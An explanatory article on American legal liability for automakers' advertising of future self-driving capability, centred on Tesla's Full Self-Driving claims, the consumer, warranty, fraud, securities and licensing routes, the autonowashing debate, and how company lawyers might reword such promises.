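# Legal liability for automakers' advertising of future self-driving capability

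## What automakers promise and which laws apply

Legal liability for advertising future self-driving arises when an automaker tells buyers or investors that a car will later drive itself, and the ability arrives years late or never. The United States has no single statute on such promises. Consumer-protection law, contract law, fraud, product liability, securities law and the licensing of car makers and dealers each cover part of the issue, and one sentence on a company's website can create liability under several of them.

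The promise behind most of the litigation dates from 19 October 2016, when Tesla announced that every car it was now building would have the hardware for full self-driving. Its blog post, which CleanTechnica reprinted in *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016), listed eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and a computer more than 40 times as powerful as the previous one. At first the new cars could do less than the old ones. Tesla warned that they would lack automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control while it calibrated the system. Tesla said it would then switch on those features by wireless software update, along with "a rapidly expanding set of entirely new features".

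In early 2017 a new Tesla owner paid $5,000 for a package called Enhanced Autopilot and another $3,000 for one called Full Self-Driving, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). The second package added nothing that the car could do on the day of delivery. This arrangement is awkward for the law because a buyer can check most of a car seller's claims on a test drive, but not claims about software that the seller has yet to finish.

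Other automakers also talk about future autonomy. General Motors said in October 2025 that it would offer "eyes-off" driving in 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. GM was describing cars it had not yet built, whereas Tesla took money for an upgrade to cars that customers already owned. This difference largely explains why most of the cases involve Tesla.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

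SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, publishes the usual scale for driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by who does which part of the driving. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under set conditions, and the human may stop supervising but must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system works only within limits, such as motorways or one district of a city, but within them it doesn't need a human to take over. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typical human driver reasonably could.

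The important legal distinction is between driver assistance, which covers everything up to Level 2, and automated driving, which covers Levels 3 to 5. (SAE calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and uses "Driver Assistance" only for Level 1.) Ford's BlueCruise and GM's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, but both are driver assistance because the driver must keep watching. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a system for slow motorway traffic, counts as automated driving. German regulators approved it at Level 3 in December 2021.

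The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the person in the seat, not how well the car drives. SAE International adds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. A car might drive for hours without a correction and still be at Level 2 because its maker expects someone to supervise it. Likewise, a prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 does not drop to Level 2 just because a test driver sits behind the wheel. An impressive demonstration therefore doesn't settle whether a buyer may stop paying attention, which is probably what the buyer cares about in a "self-driving" car.

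SAE advises against the term "self-driving" because some people use it for a car with no driver present, others for a car in which no user is doing the driving, and others for a system that does any part of the driving. The last meaning would include cruise control. A company could try to defend the term on that basis, though calling a system "full" self-driving makes the defence harder. The SAE scale is also voluntary, and a court deciding what ordinary buyers understood need not assume that they had read it.

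### What Tesla's names meant

Autoblog (2021) reported that a Tesla lawyer, Eric Williams, told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in a December 2020 email that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were both Level 2. The features under these names have changed considerably since 2014, but drivers still have a duty to supervise them.

- "Autopilot", on sale from October 2014, came to mean cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, plus steering within a lane. Tesla made it standard on new cars in April 2019 and stopped including it in January 2026.
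- "Enhanced Autopilot", announced in October 2016, added automatic parking, "Summon" (which moves the car on command from a phone or key) and "Navigate on Autopilot", which handles lane changes and interchanges on highways. The last of these arrived only in October 2018. Tesla sold the package on its own until early 2019, and again from the second quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2024.
- "Full Self-Driving Capability", also from October 2016, began as a paid claim on later software. It grew into everything in Enhanced Autopilot plus a response to traffic lights and stop signs, and steering on city streets. Tesla gave city-street driving to a small group of testers in October 2020 and to all paying owners in North America in November 2022. Elsewhere the wait was longer: in June 2026 a page for buyers in Jordan, Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, still had city-street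 steering under "Upcoming".
- "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", from spring 2024, is the current American name. The bracket replaced an earlier "(Beta)", as InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* pointed out. On its support page, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the company tells owners that the system can drive "almost anywhere" under their supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

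*Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now sells its "Full Self-Driving" system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", while American customers still subscribe to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

Tesla has also changed how it charges for Full Self-Driving. The one-off price reached $15,000 in September 2022 and fell to $8,000 in April 2024, and since February 2026 Tesla has offered only subscriptions. Subscribers who lose patience can cancel, but buyers who paid thousands of dollars up front for a feature tied to one car had to hope the software would arrive before the car wore out.

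### Four kinds of claim

Only some of what Tesla told buyers was prediction. The law treats predictions differently from statements of fact, so it helps to separate four kinds of claim.

Some claims are about what a car can do now. ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* describes a video on Tesla's website of a man riding with his hands on his knees. The video's caption includes the sentence "The car is driving itself." Anyone with access to the car can check such a claim on the day the company makes it. But it can be hard to tell which car the claim is about, because a caption can be true of the car in the video and still mislead viewers about the car on sale.

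Some claims are about the hardware a car already has. Tesla's 2016 blog post said its cars would "have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability". Tesla's website carried the claim in the present tense for years, and buyers' lawyers and judges now call it the Hardware Statement. Although the claim is about present hardware, its truth depends on what is needed for a task that no Tesla could yet perform. Until somebody writes software that does the task, nobody can be sure how much computing power or which sensors the task requires, and that question can stay open for years.

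Automakers also make claims about future ability. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in May 2017 of a coast-to-coast drive without human help, and added that "Any Tesla car with HW2" (the 2016 hardware) "will be able to do this." Taken alone, that sentence has no deadline, so a buyer can wait a decade without the claim becoming false on any particular day, and a company can keep answering that the work is still under way.

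In October 2016, Musk told reporters that Tesla should be able to demonstrate a drive from Los Angeles to New York "by the end of next year without the need for a single touch". Fehrenbacher (2016) reported the forecast the same evening in *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*, together with Musk's caution that validation and regulatory approval would take time. Musk repeated this forecast, the Cross-Country Statement, in various forms until 2019. Because it included a date, everyone could see when the deadline had passed. However, a missed deadline does not prove that the speaker was lying, and Musk had presented the drive as a goal that he felt "pretty good" about.

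Lawyers call claims about future ability and dates forward-looking statements. Companies freely mix these with other kinds of claims, sometimes within a sentence. From May 2021 Tesla's website described a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" without any action by the person in the driver's seat. Much of the legal argument is over whether such wording states the engineers' aim, as Tesla might read it, or describes the product, as a buyer might well read it.

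### Which buyer, and which words

American courts and agencies apply the reasonable consumer test, which is whether an advertisement is likely to mislead an ordinary buyer who acts reasonably. The test is objective, so a claim doesn't fail just because an engineer knew the software was years away, or succeed just because an unusually trusting buyer believed the advertisement. What the company meant by its words doesn't matter under this test.

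A misleading statement must also be material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision to buy or invest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated a statement as material if a reasonable person would "attach importance to its existence or nonexistence" when deciding on the purchase. Materiality therefore depends on what the person is buying. A statement about the hardware for full self-driving would plainly matter to someone paying for Full Self-Driving, but it is much less clear that it would matter to someone who wanted only automatic parking.

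Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that courts assume no reasonable person relies on it, so companies are free to publish it. The usual test is whether anyone could prove the statement false. Lambert notes that Tesla's German page ends with a section titled "Die Zukunft ist autonom" ("The future is autonomous"). Nobody could disprove that, and a sensible buyer seems unlikely to pay $8,000 because of it. The page also has a claim that the system is "7x safer" than human drivers. Despite its enthusiastic tone, this claim gives a number, and a footnote gives the basis of comparison, so someone with the crash data could show it to be wrong.

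Forecasts are hard to classify as either puffery or statements of fact. "I feel pretty good about this goal" sounds like opinion, but "Los Angeles to New York by the end of next year" gives a route and a deadline, and it came from the person best placed to know. A company that wants its forecasts treated as puffery has to make them less specific, which also makes them less useful as advertising.

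### The legal routes

The table lists the main routes to liability under American law. It uses California as the example of state consumer law because the best-developed cases about self-driving claims arose there. The three California statutes are the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the False Advertising Law (FAL) and the Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA). Other states have their own consumer statutes, which differ in detail.

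| Route | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, FAL and CLRA | Buyers; also public prosecutors, under the UCL and FAL | A material statement likely to mislead a reasonable consumer; buyers must also show that it cost them something | Restitution and a court order to change the advertising; damages and punitive damages under the CLRA; civil penalties for prosecutors |
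| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only | A material claim likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably; no proof of intent | An order to stop; refunds for buyers in some cases; penalties if the company breaks the order |
| Common-law fraud | Buyers | A false statement that the company knew to be false or made recklessly, meaning buyers to rely on it; reasonable reliance and a loss | Damages, and often punitive damages |
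| Negligent misrepresentation | Buyers | A false statement of fact that the company had no reasonable grounds to believe; reliance and a loss | Damages |
| Express warranty | Buyers | A factual statement or promise that became part of the bargain, and a car that did not match it; no proof of fault | The difference in value between the car as promised and the car as delivered |
| Product liability | People hurt in a crash, or their families | A defect in the design, manufacture or warnings that caused the injury | Compensation for injury or death; punitive damages for the worst conduct |
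| Securities fraud | Investors; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A material false statement made with scienter; investors must also show reliance and a loss that the falsehood caused | Investors' losses; penalties and court orders for the SEC |
| Licence action | A state motor-vehicle regulator | Misleading advertising by a company that holds a licence | Suspension or loss of the licence to make or sell cars; no money for buyers |

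Buyers have to prove the least under the consumer statutes. Fraud traditionally requires each victim to show reliance on the false statement. Under the three California statutes, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained, proof that the company made a material misrepresentation can also establish reliance, causation and damages. But the remedy is modest. Restitution in California is normally the difference between what the buyer paid and the value of what the buyer received, so a company can reduce what it owes by showing that the features it delivered had value. The CLRA also allows punitive damages, which punish the company and are added to compensation for the loss.

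Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in general terms and applies nationwide, but consumers cannot sue under it, so the FTC decides whether to act. If the agency recovers money, buyers may receive a full refund with no deduction for the value of what they received. Refunds have been harder to obtain since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not seek them through its quickest route to court. The FTC must now usually win an administrative case first, then persuade a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

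When a forecast fails, the company's state of mind is usually the hardest thing to prove, and the state of mind required varies widely by claim. A seller can breach a warranty in good faith. The FAL covers statements that a company should have known were misleading. Negligent misrepresentation covers statements made without reasonable grounds, but California courts limit it to statements about past or existing facts, so it excludes a careless promise about next year. A promise is fraud only if the company made it without intending to perform. Securities fraud requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or deliberate recklessness. A failed forecast is weak evidence of any of these states of mind, since honest engineers often miss deadlines. Lawyers for buyers and investors therefore look for emails, test results and internal schedules from the time of the statement.

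Express warranty law covers a seller's promises about a product, and the buyer need not prove fault. A seller can create such a warranty without using the word "warranty" or "guarantee". But the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, excludes statements that are merely the seller's opinion or commendation, known as puffery. It also generally gives the buyer four years from delivery to sue, unless the warranty explicitly extends to the car's future performance. This deadline suits a faulty gearbox better than software whose release keeps being postponed. An owner who took delivery in 2017 and waited for updates could run out of time to sue even if the company had never admitted that the feature was not coming.

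Product liability claims arise from crashes. An owner whose car never gains the promised self-driving capability has lost only money, and courts generally leave such losses to contract and consumer law. When someone is hurt, the automaker's earlier advertising can be evidence of what the driver believed the car could do. This evidence is most relevant to a failure-to-warn claim, which alleges that a product was unsafe because its maker did not adequately disclose a risk. The injured person may be a pedestrian who never saw an advertisement for the car.

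Investors complain that they paid too much for their shares because of what the company said about its technology. In 1995 Congress gave public companies partial protection from investors' suits over forward-looking statements. That protection does not cover customers' claims, so a car buyer may be able to challenge a forecast that shareholders cannot.

The licence route involves no private plaintiff. In California the DMV files a formal accusation, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and proposes a decision, and the department then adopts or changes it. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports the outcome of one such case, over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", in which the judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. How serious that threat is depends on how a company sells its cars. Tesla sells directly,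 so a suspended dealer licence could stop its sales in the state. Ford and GM sell through independent dealers who hold their own licences, so a regulator that objected to a national advertising campaign would have to act against the manufacturer's licence to have a similar effect.

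## The case for enforcing promises of autonomy and the case for protecting forecasts

Most of these laws use flexible standards, such as what a reasonable consumer would believe, so a judge or regulator can apply them strictly or leniently to a claim about a car's future capability. Regulators, buyers who sue and safety advocates generally want automakers held to such claims. Automakers facing these suits, business groups and some legal scholars worry more about punishing companies for forecasts that were honest but wrong. Neither side defends deliberate lies, but they disagree about confident statements that no outsider could check when the company made them.

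### Why buyers and regulators want promises enforced

Thomas LoSavio, the Tesla owner who paid $8,000 for the two packages in early 2017, filed what has become the main American consumer lawsuit over these promises. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), he saw the Hardware Statement and the Cross-Country Statement a few months before the purchase. Even an engineer at a rival company could only have guessed whether either statement was true.

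LoSavio therefore depended on Tesla's word. In August 2025, the federal judge in his case made a similar point about buyers in general, remarking that "Tesla itself serves as the primary source of product information" (quoted in a blog post on the ruling, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). The judge inferred that the few other sources, such as YouTube videos and news articles, reinforced the company's message that full self-driving was coming soon.

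Paying in advance makes this dependence worse. Full Self-Driving Capability cost $15,000 at a time when no Tesla on the road could fully drive itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla says its self-driving technology may be a ‘failure’ — but not fraud* (2022). Customers who pay in advance lose the leverage of refusing to pay for a product that doesn't work, so the company has less reason to hurry or to admit that a date has slipped. Supporters of enforcement want the law to restore some of that pressure on the company.

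Overstatement can also take sales from competitors. Suppose two automakers sell equally good driver assistance, and one adds that its car will drive itself in a year or two. Buyers can compare what the cars do today but not what they will do later, so the company making the claim gains sales. TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in ‘self-driving’ cars* (2020) suggests that Tesla may have sold more cars with Autopilot because it oversold the system. The article gives no sales figures, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the Autopilot name from the appeal of a fast electric car.

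There is better evidence that honest advertising is feasible. When the California DMV ruled against Tesla in December 2025, its director, Steve Gordon, said that Tesla could resolve the matter with "simple steps" that other automakers and autonomous-vehicle companies had managed to take. If he is right, the rule is cheap to obey, and a regulator that ignored violations would mainly be penalising the companies that had complied. (A competitor can itself sue over false advertising under a federal statute, the Lanham Act, but buyers, investors and regulators have brought most of the American cases about self-driving.)

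Gordon also presented the decision as a safety measure, although the case was about words on a website. Safety is probably the most important argument for enforcement, because a driver who trusts the software too much can kill a pedestrian who never bought anything from Tesla, while the financial harm of overpaying for it falls on the buyer.

### Autonowashing

Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with machines, gave the safety problem a name in *Autonowashing* (2020). The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. The consultancy Guidehouse Insights quotes Dixon's definition, which covers "unverified or misleading claims" that misrepresent how much human supervision a system needs. Gizmodo Australia quotes a broader description of autonowashing as the gap between how marketing and the media present vehicle automation and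 what the technology can do.

Because the definition includes the word "unverified", a company can autonowash without saying anything it knows to be false. American advertising law is similar, in that the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. But the definition concerns only supervision, so "Our 2028 model will drive itself" is autonowashing only if it leads people to supervise the 2026 model less.

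Dixon traces the danger to drivers' beliefs about what the car can do, which they form from its name, its advertising and the news coverage that repeats them. Drivers who overestimate the car trust it in situations it can't handle, take both hands off the wheel and stop watching the road, so they are slow to react when the system makes a mistake. Dixon told TNW that this "miscalibrated trust" arises when drivers don't understand the car but think they do. She thinks SAE's levels do little to help such drivers because they are "not made to be consumed at a glance".

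The driver supervising a driver-assistance system is part of its safety equipment. PAVE's *Autonowashing* (2020), a notice for a panel discussion with Dixon, makes this point by comparing the driver to a processor or a sensor. An automaker would not knowingly sell a car with a degraded camera, and on this view, advertising that makes drivers less attentive does comparable damage.

Another example is "The Future", Mercedes-Benz's 2016 campaign for its E-Class, a car with driver assistance. The advertisement included the question "Is the world truly ready for a vehicle that can drive itself?" and the answer that, ready or not, the future was here. The campaign appeared around the time Joshua Brown died in a Tesla using Autopilot. According to TNW, consumers complained that the advertisement was misleading and the FTC became involved. Mercedes-Benz at first defended the campaign, then withdrew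 it. Dixon said the company had been much more cautious since.

Dixon wants automakers to adopt common, plain terms and to improve driver monitoring, which she called "the final step in calibrating trust". At the time, Tesla checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. People can fool such a sensor or fall asleep with their hands on the wheel. A car that reliably detects a distracted driver is safer whatever its maker calls it, which suggests a limit to what advertising law can do.

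Dixon's paper cites studies in which marketing and media descriptions affected what people thought a system could do, and later how they used it. Her own case studies can show how overtrust might arise, but not how many crashes a particular name has caused. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) makes the stronger claim that poor guidance on terms such as "self-driving" has led "directly and indirectly" to numerous accidents. "Indirectly" is a broad term, and a court in a crash case would need to know what the particular driver had seen and believed.

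### Proximity-driven liability

Lawyers have traditionally assumed that a manufacturer loses control of a product after selling it. Bryant Walker Smith (2013) argued in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, published in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in 2014, that connected cars undermine this assumption. He used "proximity" to mean a seller's information about, access to and control over its products, their users and their uses. He argued that as proximity grows, the seller's duties to anyone the product endangers could grow too.

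The argument depends on how courts decide what counts as reasonable care. They weigh the risk of harm against the burden of preventing it, so when prevention gets cheaper, courts can reasonably expect more of it. Take the duty to warn customers about a danger that the maker discovers after the sale. An influential summary of American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, recognises this duty only under several conditions:

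- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- the seller can identify the people who need a warning, and can assume that they don't know about the risk;
- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The drafters thought such warnings would always be costly because they pictured a company searching old sales records for addresses. A company that can put a message on the dashboard doesn't need those addresses.

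A duty to update products is more controversial, and courts have repeatedly refused to impose one. Smith noted that the three leading exceptions came from aviation, where manufacturers advise customers on maintenance and overhaul long after a sale. Automakers that send software to their cars have a similar continuing relationship with their customers. He also suggested that each software update might legally count as a new sale. A court would then consider what the company knew on the date of the latest update rather than when the car left the factory.

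This would matter a great deal for a product like Full Self-Driving. In 2016, an automaker might plausibly have said that it did not expect drivers to misunderstand the name. That claim would be harder to make after its cars had collected years of data on drivers who ignored alerts. The automaker could hardly argue that correcting the misunderstanding would be too expensive, since it could do so on the car's screen.

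Even so, the theory supports only part of the case for enforcement, because it concerns physical danger and gives little help to an owner like LoSavio who wants money back for a feature that never arrived. The main exception is the duty to market only products that match the seller's "representations", which Smith lists among the basic obligations of any seller and which is much older than connected cars. Smith also mentions a General Motors dispute that somewhat resembles the later complaints about Tesla's hardware. Owners whose cars had only analogue equipment sued for breach of contract and misrepresentation when the mobile networks behind GM's OnStar service finished switching to digital.

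Smith recognised that wider duties, such as a duty to provide updates, might discourage companies from selling updatable products if updates are expensive to develop and test. He thought courts might respond by treating the lack of remote updates as a defect in itself.

### Why defendants and business groups want forecasts protected

Forecasts about self-driving have often been wrong, and not just at Tesla. Smith observed in 2013 that several companies had said they intended to sell some kind of "autonomous" or "self-driving" car by 2020, and he cited reports about GM, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz. At the end of 2020, none of the three was selling a car that could drive without supervision. The companies probably misjudged how hard the problem was, since it is unlikely that so many of them were all lying.

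Engineers still disagreed about the reasons years later. In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed research on topics from cameras to road design and found "no consensus about the nature of the critical obstacles". They also noted that some developers had described highly automated private cars as almost ready for sale while several major carmakers were scaling back to simpler driver assistance. Defendants can cite this disagreement as evidence that informed people held different views in good faith. But an optimistic company could also see competitors scaling back, which was a reason to state its own forecasts less confidently.

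Taking money in advance also weakens the comparison with other automakers. A company that misjudges its own research programme mostly wastes its own money, but one that sells the expected result as an optional extra passes some of that risk to its customers. The fact that the company made an honest mistake is not in itself a reason for customers to bear that risk.

Defendants also warn that obstacles look obvious once a deadline has passed, which makes it easy to conclude that the company must have known about them. Securities lawyers call this reasoning "fraud by hindsight". Tesla made the same objection in late 2022, when it asked the court to dismiss the LoSavio case. "Mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud," its lawyers wrote in the motion, which Teslarati's *Tesla FSD’s prolonged release doesn’t make it a ‘fraud,’ company says* quotes at length. They added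 that courts had often refused to infer fraudulent intent from a company's later failure to perform.

Tesla also argued in its motion that the buyers knew their cars were not fully autonomous and that progress depended on software development and regulators, and that nothing in the complaint showed a promise of full autonomy by a specified date. This is a good answer to someone who claims to have bought a finished self-driving car, but a weaker one to the Hardware Statement, which was not about dates or regulators. Tesla has since replaced its hardware several times, and *Court Certifies Damages and Injunctive Relief Classes Against Tesla*, by the buyers' lawyers at CPM Legal, points to Musk's admission in 2024 that customers who had bought the package might need an upgrade. The admission suggests that the Hardware Statement was wrong, but it doesn't show what Tesla knew in 2016, so the warning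 about hindsight still applies to a fraud claim. That warning matters much less under the consumer statutes, which don't require intent.

Forecasts can also help the people who hear them. Smith cites a 2013 estimate that the average car on American roads was more than eleven years old. Someone choosing a car that may last that long has good reason to ask what its maker expects the software to do later. Someone who learns that GM plans "eyes-off" driving for 2028 may prefer to wait. Investors need to know how a company will spend its research budget, which is partly why Congress gave forecasts some protection from investors' lawsuits. But a forecast helps only if the company believes it and gives some idea of how uncertain it is.

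Tesla has made a related argument about safety. After a fatal crash in March 2018, it wrote that the consequences would be "extremely severe" if the public avoided Autopilot because of a mistaken belief that it was less safe (Vincent 2018, in *Ethical Implications*). This argument holds only if Autopilot is safer than ordinary driving. Even then, it would justify telling people about the system's present safety record, but not telling them that the car will soon drive itself.

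Finally, lawsuits are expensive even for companies that win. The brief filed with the *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says a single large class action can cost tens of millions of dollars to defend. An executive who compares this with the small benefit of publishing a target date might well delete the date, even if it was honest. However, the brief is about class actions in general, and it is an inference that their expense would keep automakers quiet about engineering plans.

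Smith offers some support for protecting forecasts. He warns that companies unable to estimate their legal risks may make poor decisions about pricing and releasing products. If this slows the adoption of safer products, he writes, the costs may sometimes "be measured in lives lost". But he doesn't conclude that companies should always get legal certainty. Uncertainty can discourage activities that harm outsiders, and a rule that protects a manufacturer may leave the injured person to pay.

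### Where the two views part

The sides disagree about whether a forecast asserts a fact. Tesla's lawyers treat its predictions as statements of aspiration. Buyers can reply that when a company makes a prediction about a product it is building, it implies that it currently has decent grounds for the prediction. Perera (2025), in *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, reported that the federal appeals court for the western states had upheld the dismissal of investors' suit against Tesla, partly because they had not identified an actionable false statement. Consumer law has different tests, so the ruling doesn't settle what a car buyer may claim.

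They also disagree about whether a warning can correct the impression a misleading name gives. Tesla's 2022 motion relied on its website and user manuals, which told drivers that the cars were not autonomous. Vincent quotes Tab Turner, a lawyer who specialises in defective vehicles, as saying that "warnings alone are never the answer to a design problem." Turner was talking about design, but critics of the names argue similarly that if a name creates the misunderstanding, the company should change it. Tesla can answer that a buyer who has read the warning is not deceived, and can also invoke the constitutional protection of commercial speech.

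Each side can use the same facts about a crash. Tesla said that Walter Huang, the driver in the March 2018 crash, had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of a highway divider but took no action. Tesla took this as evidence that he was at fault for not paying attention. On Dixon's account, marketing that teaches drivers to trust the car too much can be expected to produce this kind of inattention. Evidence about what the driver had read, and what he had experienced on earlier trips, would help decide between the two explanations, but a driver who has died cannot provide it.

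Whether buyers can sue together may matter more in practice than any of these points. Few people will hire a lawyer for years to recover $8,000, so most buyers will probably never sue without a class action. But a class action may also pressure a company to settle even a weak case. In October 2026 the appeals court threw out the order that had let Tesla customers in California sue as a class, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported. The drivers have asked the full court to clarify the standard, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

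People also disagree about whether liability makes companies' claims more accurate or only leads them to say less. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving after the California DMV filed its accusations in November 2023. The new name gives buyers information that the old one lacked. Mercedes-Benz withdrew its E-Class campaign. Those who want forecasts protected fear that companies will mostly withdraw their claims, and will stop publishing target dates and technical plans as well as slogans. Supporters of enforcement may be willing to accept some of that loss, because companies that stopped making promises about the future could no longer charge customers $8,000 for them.

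## Why company lawyers advise saying less

A third view, mainly about how companies should act under existing law, is that an automaker should keep quiet about future self-driving even if its engineers sincerely expect to deliver it. An honest forecast can still turn out to be wrong, and the company may then spend years proving that it was honest, which it would not have to do if it had never published a forecast.

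Company lawyers advise saying less because, under American law, a buyer or investor can often sue over a claim that a company made but can rarely sue over plans it kept to itself. Nobody has a general right to know what an automaker hopes to sell years from now. No customer could have complained if GM had never announced "eyes-off" driving for 2028, but now that it has, a delay would at least raise questions about what the company knew in 2025.

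### When silence is safe

The Supreme Court explained this asymmetry in a case about fuel oil. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored bulk liquids, including a heavy fuel oil containing close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in fuel oil at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued. An SEC rule called Item 303 requires companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue, and Moab argued that breaching it was enough to support a securities-fraud claim.

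In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue over "pure omissions" under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers false and misleading statements. A pure omission occurs when a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no special meaning. Investors can still sue over half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead because they leave out necessary facts. A court must therefore identify a statement before it can consider what the company left out.

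An automaker that has never mentioned autonomy can usually keep a failed prototype to itself. If it announces that its cars have all the sensors they need to drive themselves but omits its own tests suggesting otherwise, it has told a half-truth at best. A statement about future capability can therefore oblige a company to disclose more, including facts it would rather keep private.

Law firms explained the ruling to their clients. Manatt's *The Bounds of Silence* pointed out that even a company with a regulatory duty to disclose something is liable under this rule only if the omission makes its earlier statements misleading. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quoted the Court's definition of a pure omission. Both firms wrote for companies in general, not automakers.

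Silence still has legal risks. The SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules, so a public company may have to report that its self-driving programme is failing if the failure is likely to hurt its revenue. Investors can also sue over required facts that a company leaves out of the registration statement for new securities. *Macquarie* also does not apply to claims by car buyers. Under California consumer law, buyers can sometimes sue over what a seller left out, mainly when the omission contradicts something the seller said or conceals a safety hazard.

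The most important limit on this advice is safety. If an automaker learns from its data that drivers are falling asleep while its system steers, it has to warn them, and may have to recall the cars, whether or not it ever advertised the system. A lawyer who recommended silence would worsen the company's position, because an injured person can bring a failure-to-warn claim without pointing to any advertisement. The sensible advice is to explain the system's current limits in detail while saying little about future capabilities.

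### One sentence, several plaintiffs

Vincent quotes a version of the Hardware Statement in which Tesla said its cars had the hardware for full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". A buyer who wants a refund can rely on the part about hardware. An investor can argue that the same words inflated the share price, and a state regulator can call them misleading advertising by a licensed company. Someone hurt in a crash can use the safety comparison to explain why the driver looked away. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages over a fatal Autopilot crash, in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

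Each of these opponents must meet a different standard, and beating one doesn't stop the others. In December 2025, Tesla defeated its investors' suit but lost to the California DMV.

Opponents also compare what a company tells different audiences. In the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the investors compared Musk's timelines with letters that Tesla had sent to the California DMV in late 2020 and March 2021. The judges found that the letters could not show that Musk's earlier forecasts were false when he made them. They added that Tesla had never told the DMV that the timeline was impossible, and had described Musk as "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". Tesla won the argument, but it had to defend in federal court letters it had written to a state agency for other reasons.

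The comparison becomes more dangerous in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. The buyers' lawyer can put an advertisement next to an engineer's email from the same week. Engineers write bluntly about faults because finding them is their job, so even a well-run project will probably produce some pessimistic emails. But an email saying "no chance by December" looks terrible beside an advertisement promising self-driving by December, even if five colleagues disagreed with the engineer.

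Attorney-client privilege can make the evidence lopsided. It lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but it generally doesn't cover engineers' discussions with each other. A jury might read the engineers' doubts and never learn that a lawyer had carefully checked the advertisement, unless the company gave up the privilege to prove it.

Investors often lose before discovery begins. The 1995 law that protects some forecasts also generally halts discovery in securities cases while a judge considers whether to dismiss them. The investors in the Ninth Circuit case relied partly on confidential witnesses, but the judges found those witnesses' allegations too vague. Buyers suing under state consumer law don't face this automatic halt, so their lawyers have a better chance of seeing the company's emails.

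### How a lawyer might rewrite a promise

There is little public evidence of what automakers' lawyers advise about self-driving claims, largely because the advice is privileged, and there are few first-hand accounts from marketing staff. The best evidence is indirect and comes from law firms' general memos, court filings, and the cautious wording that companies publish. The following review is therefore reconstructed from the legal tests, not taken from any automaker's known procedure.

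Suppose an automaker's marketing staff propose this sentence: "Every car we build today has the hardware to drive itself more safely than you can, and by the end of next year it will."

The lawyer would probably first ask for a substantiation file, which is the evidence the company holds for each claim on the day it publishes it. The engineers can prove which cameras and computer are in the car, but not yet that these parts are sufficient for self-driving, and they have no crash record for a product that doesn't exist. So the lawyer strikes out the claim about sufficient hardware and the comparison with human drivers, leaving "Every car we build today has eight cameras and a computer that we can update remotely, and by the end of next year it will drive itself."

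The file is also useful later if the forecast fails, because dated test results and a reasoned schedule are good evidence that the company believed it. But if the file contains an engineer's note that the schedule is impossible and the company publishes the claim anyway, the note is very strong evidence for buyers who sue.

The lawyer then checks that the tense matches what the company can prove. "It will drive itself" promises a result, whereas "we are developing software intended to let it drive itself" describes work in progress and stays true as long as the work continues. The present tense isn't automatically safer, though. It made the Hardware Statement harder to defend as a mere prediction.

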